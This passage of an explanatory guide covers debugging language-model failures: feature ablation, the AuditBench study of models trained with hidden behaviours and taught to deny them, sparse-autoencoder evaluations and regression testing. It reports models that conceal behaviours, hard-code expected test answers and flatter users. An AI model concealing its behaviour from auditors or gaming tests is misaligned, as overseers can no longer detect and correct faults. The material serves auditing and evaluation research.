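Steering shows that a feature can cause a behaviour, but not that it caused a particular failure. Suppose adding a feature makes a chatbot that was working correctly invent citations. When a user's chatbot invented citations, that feature may have been inactive, and the cause may have been an instruction to end every answer with a reference. Researchers may also add more of a feature than any prompt normally produces.

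Subtracting a feature from the faulty model is closer to the right test, but it can also mislead. A developer who subtracts more of the feature than was present may push the model towards an opposite behaviour that hides the failure without removing its cause.

A better test is an *ablation* on the failing case, in which the developer sets the feature to its average level, changes nothing else and runs the prompt many times. Suppose the chatbot invents a citation in 60 of 100 normal runs, in 20 with the suspected feature at its average, and in 58 after an equally large change along a random direction. This is good evidence that the feature contributed to this failure. If the ablation changes nothing, the feature may still have contributed, because another feature with a similar role can sometimes take its place.

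Even a successful ablation doesn't show why the feature was active. It may have been an appropriate response to the prompt, or training may have linked the feature to the wrong kind of input. The developer would have to change the prompt or the training data to find out.

### AuditBench

Dupre la Tour and Mossing knew which behaviour they were investigating. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal evidence helps an investigator discover an unknown behaviour. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or inventing citations about AI safety.

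The team trained each behaviour into models in four ways. Some models learned it from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The team then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using one of two methods. According to the team's blog post, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the stronger method.

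An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It ended each run with up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
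| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only prompt the model. Their advantage came from the helper model, which wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same methods were no better than chat. The comparison therefore reflects both the kind of evidence each tool provides and how well the researchers packaged the tool.

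Five of the tools used the model's internals, including honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. These tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admissions. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

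Sparse autoencoders did help in one case. With chat alone, the agent identified a document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With a list of active features, several of which concerned regulation and AI governance, it succeeded in eight. But with either of two prompting tools, it succeeded in 15.

### Evidence that the agents didn't use

A tool often found a useful clue that the agent failed to follow up. For example, one model wrote programs that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The autoencoder found an active feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is closely related to this behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

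In other runs, the tool misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. Agents also neglected tools, never using plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

The agent also failed to use clues from prompting. Summaries of conversations with one model directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for flattery. A stronger agent might therefore get more from every tool, whether or not the tool examines the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better agents may need less help using these tools.

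AuditBench also differs from most debugging. A developer with a failing case knows the behaviour and wants its cause, whereas the agent in AuditBench had to find the behaviour and did not have to explain it. The low scores for sparse autoencoders are therefore stronger evidence against using them to search for unknown faults than against using them to examine a known one.

### How the test models were trained

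Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much such results depend on how researchers implant a behaviour. They used seven methods to train 61 small models to have harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

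The results of the methods for reading the models' internals still varied widely between models. They depended on the training method, how the researchers generated the data and the base model, and no ranking of the training methods held across every habit and tool. Models that learned their habit during the original preference training, from altered data mixed in, were usually among the hardest to read. Learning a habit this way is closer to how a real fault would arise than learning it from extra training on a single subject.

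The researchers also trained 96 student models on the outputs of other models, most of which already had a habit. An investigator using activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in students of trained models, compared with 41.1% in models that had learned it directly. The rate was 5.6% for students of models trained on preference pairs. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

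These models had about a billion weights, and larger ones may give different results. But the findings suggest that tests with implanted behaviours often overstate how well internal tools would work on faults that arise by accident. The best results also generally required a reference model for comparison. When a product gets worse after an update, its developer can often use the old version.

An investigator who has a reference model may still not need to look at the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a method that isolates the main change between two models' weights. On AuditBench, this method was much better than earlier ones for models trained on documents but hardly helped with those trained on conversations. A second method, which compares only the two models' token probabilities, did equally well.

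### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

A feature's label is useful for debugging only if the feature reflects something the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training autoencoders with some parts kept at or near their random starting values. The "frozen decoder" version fixed the feature directions, and the "frozen encoder" version fixed the part that determines when each feature is active. In the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

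To measure interpretability, the researchers had one language model write a label for each of 200 features. A second model then used the label to guess which of 100 passages activated the feature, half of which did. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the baseline 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. The results on three other measures, for one layer of the model Gemma 2 2B, were:

| Version | Reconstruction | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing a fact |
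|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test checks whether changing some features can make the model say, for example, that Paris is in Japan, while it still answers correctly that people in Paris speak French.

The baselines are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction the trained autoencoder learned, while two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen version was also free to learn when each feature should be active, which is what the interpretability score measures. When that part stayed random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. No single baseline matched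 the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen directions came closest at predicting concepts but did much worse at editing facts.

The result still undermines the common argument that features must be real because people can label them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* provides separate evidence against that argument. Autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, often got interpretability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real models.

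Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders recovered mainly the directions that appeared most often. If real models are similar, an autoencoder may have no feature for the cause of a rare failure.

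### The replies

The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version is more cautious and describes the results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on autoencoders.

Other tests do separate trained features from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment on the part of a language model that identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. When researchers tried to control this part by changing a few features, frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match related items, including formal mathematics and biomedical terms. Trained features beat a fully random set in 16 of 17 comparisons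 and tied in the other.

The quality of the tests remains a problem. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six standard measures and advises against using two of them. With some settings, scores on those two fell the longer an autoencoder trained. When Chanin compared similar autoencoders, a different one scored highest on many of the measures for each of three random seeds. Developers therefore can't rely on small differences in published scores to choose an autoencoder.

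### When internal evidence is worth the effort

The strongest argument for using sparse autoencoders in debugging is that they can suggest causes nobody has thought of. *Position* (2025) argues for this use. It accepts that simpler methods may be better for detecting or changing a concept the developer already has in mind, but notes that most of the negative results come from such tasks. The provocative feature fits this argument, since nobody had to propose it in advance. AuditBench is evidence against it, because the agents were looking for unknown behaviours and the autoencoders rarely helped them.

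Internal tools also require more preparation than prompting, because the developer needs the weights and an autoencoder trained on the right model and layer. The results may depend on the autoencoder, since Korznikov and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. A developer could repeat the analysis with a second autoencoder and take a suspected feature more seriously if a similar one appears again.

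Developers can often test the same idea more easily by editing the prompt. Suppose the top-ranked feature for the chatbot's invented citations responds to instructions about formatting references. The developer can delete that instruction from the prompt and count the invented citations again, without editing any activations. If the top feature instead responds to the style of exam questions, and the prompt doesn't mention exams, there is no obvious line to delete. The developer can then ablate the feature on the failing prompts, or rewrite the users' questions to sound less like an exam, and see whether the failure rate falls.

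## Confirming the diagnosis and testing the fix

A developer who has found a likely cause, whether in a prompt, a training set or a model's activations, still has to test it. A change in the failure rate supports the diagnosis if the developer changed little besides the suspected cause and measured the rate on cases they hadn't used to find it.

If several things change at once, any of them could explain the result. If the developer reruns only the cases that led to the diagnosis, the failure rate will probably fall even if the change does nothing, because some of those cases failed by chance.

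Suppose the developer suspects that the chatbot invents citations after an empty search because its prompt tells it to end every answer with a reference. They collect new questions for which the search finds nothing and run each one with and without that instruction. As a control, they also try deleting an unrelated instruction of similar length. If the diagnosis is right, the reference instruction should matter much less when the search finds articles. If deleting it reduces invented citations by the same proportion in both situations, the instruction contributes to the failures, but not because of empty searches.

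### Fixes that only suppress the symptom

A fix can work on the reported case without removing the cause. If the developer adds "Do not cite articles about this drug" to the prompt, the chatbot may stop inventing a citation for the reported question, but it will keep inventing them for other drugs. If they add "Never cite articles", it may stop giving any citations, real or invented. Anthropic's December 2024 patch similarly stopped the failure its engineers had seen but hid a deeper compiler fault.

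The developer tests the fix on questions about other drugs, in case it is too narrow, and on questions for which a good article exists, in case it is so broad that the chatbot no longer cites the article. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes testing Claude's web search the same way, with questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A team that tests only for missing searches may end up with a model that searches for almost everything.

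How much a successful fix reveals about the cause depends on what the developer changed.

| Change | What a lower failure rate shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a line from the prompt | The line contributed to the failures | Why the model responded to it that way |
| Adding an instruction | The prompt can suppress the behaviour | Where the behaviour came from |
| Filtering the output | The filter recognises the failure | The whole question of cause |
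| Rolling back a configuration | Something in the update contributed | Which change it was, and whether it only exposed an older fault |
| Removing training data and retraining | The examples contributed, if removing random ones has less effect | Whether other data teach the same behaviour |
| Changing a reward and retraining | The reward contributed, if a copy retrained with the old reward keeps the behaviour | Which feature of the answers earned the reward |
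| Editing weights directly | Those weights can change the answer | Whether they caused the original error |

OpenAI used two of these methods in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm quickly, and began restoring the previous model the next day. The rollback removed the whole update, which had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. To test this, the company could retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change or pair of changes each time.

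Direct edits to weights are especially hard to interpret. ROME and MEMIT alter selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a factual question. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) finds that these edits seem to work by distorting the model's attention while leaving the old fact in place. That could explain why adversarial prompts can bring the old answer back. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models give the new answer even to negated questions. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is not.

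*EngramEdit* (2026) shows how to test such edits more thoroughly. After making 2,000 edits, it tested the model on 4,000 rewordings that hadn't been used for editing and on 20,000 related questions whose answers should have stayed the same. It counted the related questions that the model got right before the edits and wrong afterwards. For 98% of the rewordings, the success rate was between 97% and 99%. However, an edit counted as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, even if the model would have said something else.

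### How many runs a fix needs

Suppose the chatbot invents a citation in 6% of its answers, and the developer hopes a fix will lower this to 2%. Ten clean reruns are only weak evidence that the fix worked, because a chatbot that still fails 6% of the time will give ten clean answers in a row 54% of the time, compared with 82% for one that fails 2% of the time.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of runs needed. If the runs of the two versions are independent, it becomes

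N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

N is the number of runs of each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after the fix. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Here N is 7.85 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 373, and some other versions of the formula give slightly more. The developer should plan for about 375 runs of each version and expect about 22 failures before the fix and 8 after it, if the fix works as hoped. The runs should also cover many different questions.

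The developer needs fewer questions if both versions answer the same ones. *McNemar's test* uses only the questions on which the versions differ, and compares how many the fix repaired with how many it broke. If the fix repairs 4% of the questions and breaks none, about 190 questions are enough. If it repairs 5% and breaks 1%, the developer needs about 290. Across 40 comparisons of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that using the same questions reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15.

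A fix is also easier to test on inputs that often trigger the failure. If the chatbot invents citations in 40% of its answers to questions whose search returns nothing, about 30 such questions for each version are enough to detect a drop to 10%. That test can't show whether the fix harms other answers, so the developer also needs a broader test.

### Turning failures into a regression set

A *regression* is a failure on something that worked before a change. To catch regressions, developers keep a *regression set* of test cases that they rerun after each change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends filling it with core tasks and past failures, and running it whenever the model, the prompt, the search ranking or a large part of the underlying documents changes. The tests should check that answers follow rules, such as citing only articles that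 exist, because the wording of a good answer can vary.

Anthropic suggests starting a test set with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Husain and Shankar say that these sets often grow to 100 or more. After the problems with Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of tests on each model for every system prompt change, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

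Training material from Anthropic gives an example of a failure such a set can catch. An insurer's instruction file for a coding agent prohibits logging full responses from the claims system. Someone deletes that line to shorten the file, because an automatic check already looks for fields marked as personal data. In a regression test, the agent is then asked to add logging, and it logs a free-text field that contains a customer's name and phone number. Nobody had marked that field, so the automatic check passes, but the regression test fails.

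The developer should store each failing case with several variants and hide perhaps a third of them while working on the fix. If a revised prompt passes 98% of the visible cases but only 80% of the hidden ones, the developer has probably fitted it to the visible cases without removing the fault. After using the hidden cases to choose between prompts, the developer needs new hidden cases.

Anthropic advises that a regression set should pass nearly 100% of the time. Requiring exactly 100% is impractical for a model with random failures. Suppose the developer runs 50 cases ten times each and accepts a failure rate of 2%. A chatbot that fails 2% of the time will almost never pass all 500 runs. A limit of 17 failures would wrongly reject this chatbot about 1% of the time, and would accept one that fails 6% of the time in fewer than 1% of tests. But if a single case starts to fail every time, it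 adds only ten failures, and the total will stay within the limit about a quarter of the time. The developer therefore also needs a limit for each case or slice.

As models improve, some test cases stop distinguishing between versions. Developers can leave out a case that every version passes when comparing two prompts, and run it only occasionally to check whether the fault has returned. A case that every version fails may itself be faulty. Anthropic says that if a leading model never succeeds in many attempts, the problem is usually in the task or the grading.

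### Growing the tests together with the prompt

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) tests a system for building a regression set while revising a prompt. The user marks a wrong answer and explains why it is wrong. The system generates three similar inputs, and the user labels them to check whether the explanation holds beyond the original case. The system then suggests a change to the prompt, adds all the examples to the test set, and shows the old and new answers side by side.

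In one experiment, simulated users followed fixed rules about which comments a website should remove. After one round, accuracy on comments from real websites rose from 40.3% to 50.2%. When the researchers skipped the explanation and the similar cases, it rose only to 42.8%. This supports testing a diagnosis on similar cases before changing the prompt. However, 50% is still poor for a yes-or-no decision, and accuracy reached 59% after seven rounds.

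The researchers also asked 16 people, recruited through university mailing lists, to write moderation instructions. Participants used the system and a basic prompt editor for up to ten minutes each. Their test sets averaged 14.2 examples with the system and 7.9 without it. They marked the model's answer wrong at least once for 52% of the examples with the system and 27% without it, so the system's examples were better at exposing failures.

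Participants then labelled 20 held-out comments according to the rules they had intended. The model's decisions matched these labels better with prompts written using the system (F1 = 0.69) than with prompts written in the basic editor (F1 = 0.56, p = 0.024). The basic editor had no generated examples, similar cases or suggested prompt changes, so the study can't show which of these helped. One participant noted that the test set keeps growing and wanted to hide cases whose answers no longer changed.

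### Failures that a better average hides

Suppose a company updates the model in its chatbot and tests both versions on the same 1,000 questions.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 770 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 150 |

The update fixes 50 cases and breaks 30, so accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is fairly good evidence of an overall improvement. But if the 30 newly broken cases include warnings about dangerous drug combinations, the company shouldn't release the update.

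Researchers call newly broken cases *negative flips*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by the total number of cases, which gives a rate of 3% in this example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the 800 cases the old version got right, which gives 3.75%.

Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the five main comparisons, the new version was more accurate on average. But on one programming benchmark, it failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems the old version had solved. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

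Larger models have regressions too. *ReCatcher* (2025) found that GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at handling missing imports and declarations in code. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the required Python, and that Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. A program that expects a fixed format can fail on such an answer even if the content is right.

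Some apparent regressions are only random variation. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) therefore tested Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times on each of 2,000 exam questions. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall. By Cacioli's measure, it was reliably better than Llama 3 on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Single runs at temperature zero missed 42% of these differences, and 25% of the differences they showed were not reliable.

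The measure is too lenient, because it counts a difference of two correct answers in ten as reliable. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Cacioli shuffled the version labels to test how many questions would appear to get worse results by chance. Chance could explain the number found between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, but not the number between the two Llama versions. The results by subject are clearer evidence of regressions. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics while it improved in law, psychology and economics.

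*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) also looks for regressions in groups of related cases, called slices, and sets a threshold for each one, such as the old version's score. The developer should allow a margin below that score, because even an unchanged system could score lower in nearly half the slices by chance.

Several methods reduce newly broken cases by keeping the new model close to the old one. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) uses distillation, in which the new model learns partly by imitating the old one's predictions. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) takes a weighted average of the two models' weights. In text classification, this cut newly broken cases to as little as a third while keeping the gain in accuracy. For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on that reduced newly broken cases by up to about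 40%. The paper also found more of these cases in updates with a smaller overall gain, so a minor update isn't necessarily safe.

A company can also keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests, estimating risk from signals such as the new model's confidence. No signal worked best for every task and update. In one comparison, the method repaired 29% of the newly broken programming problems and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems out of 164. In two other comparisons they highlight, it repaired 31% and 40% of the newly broken cases with the better signal but brought no clear overall gain, because the old model failed on some requests that the new one would have answered correctly.
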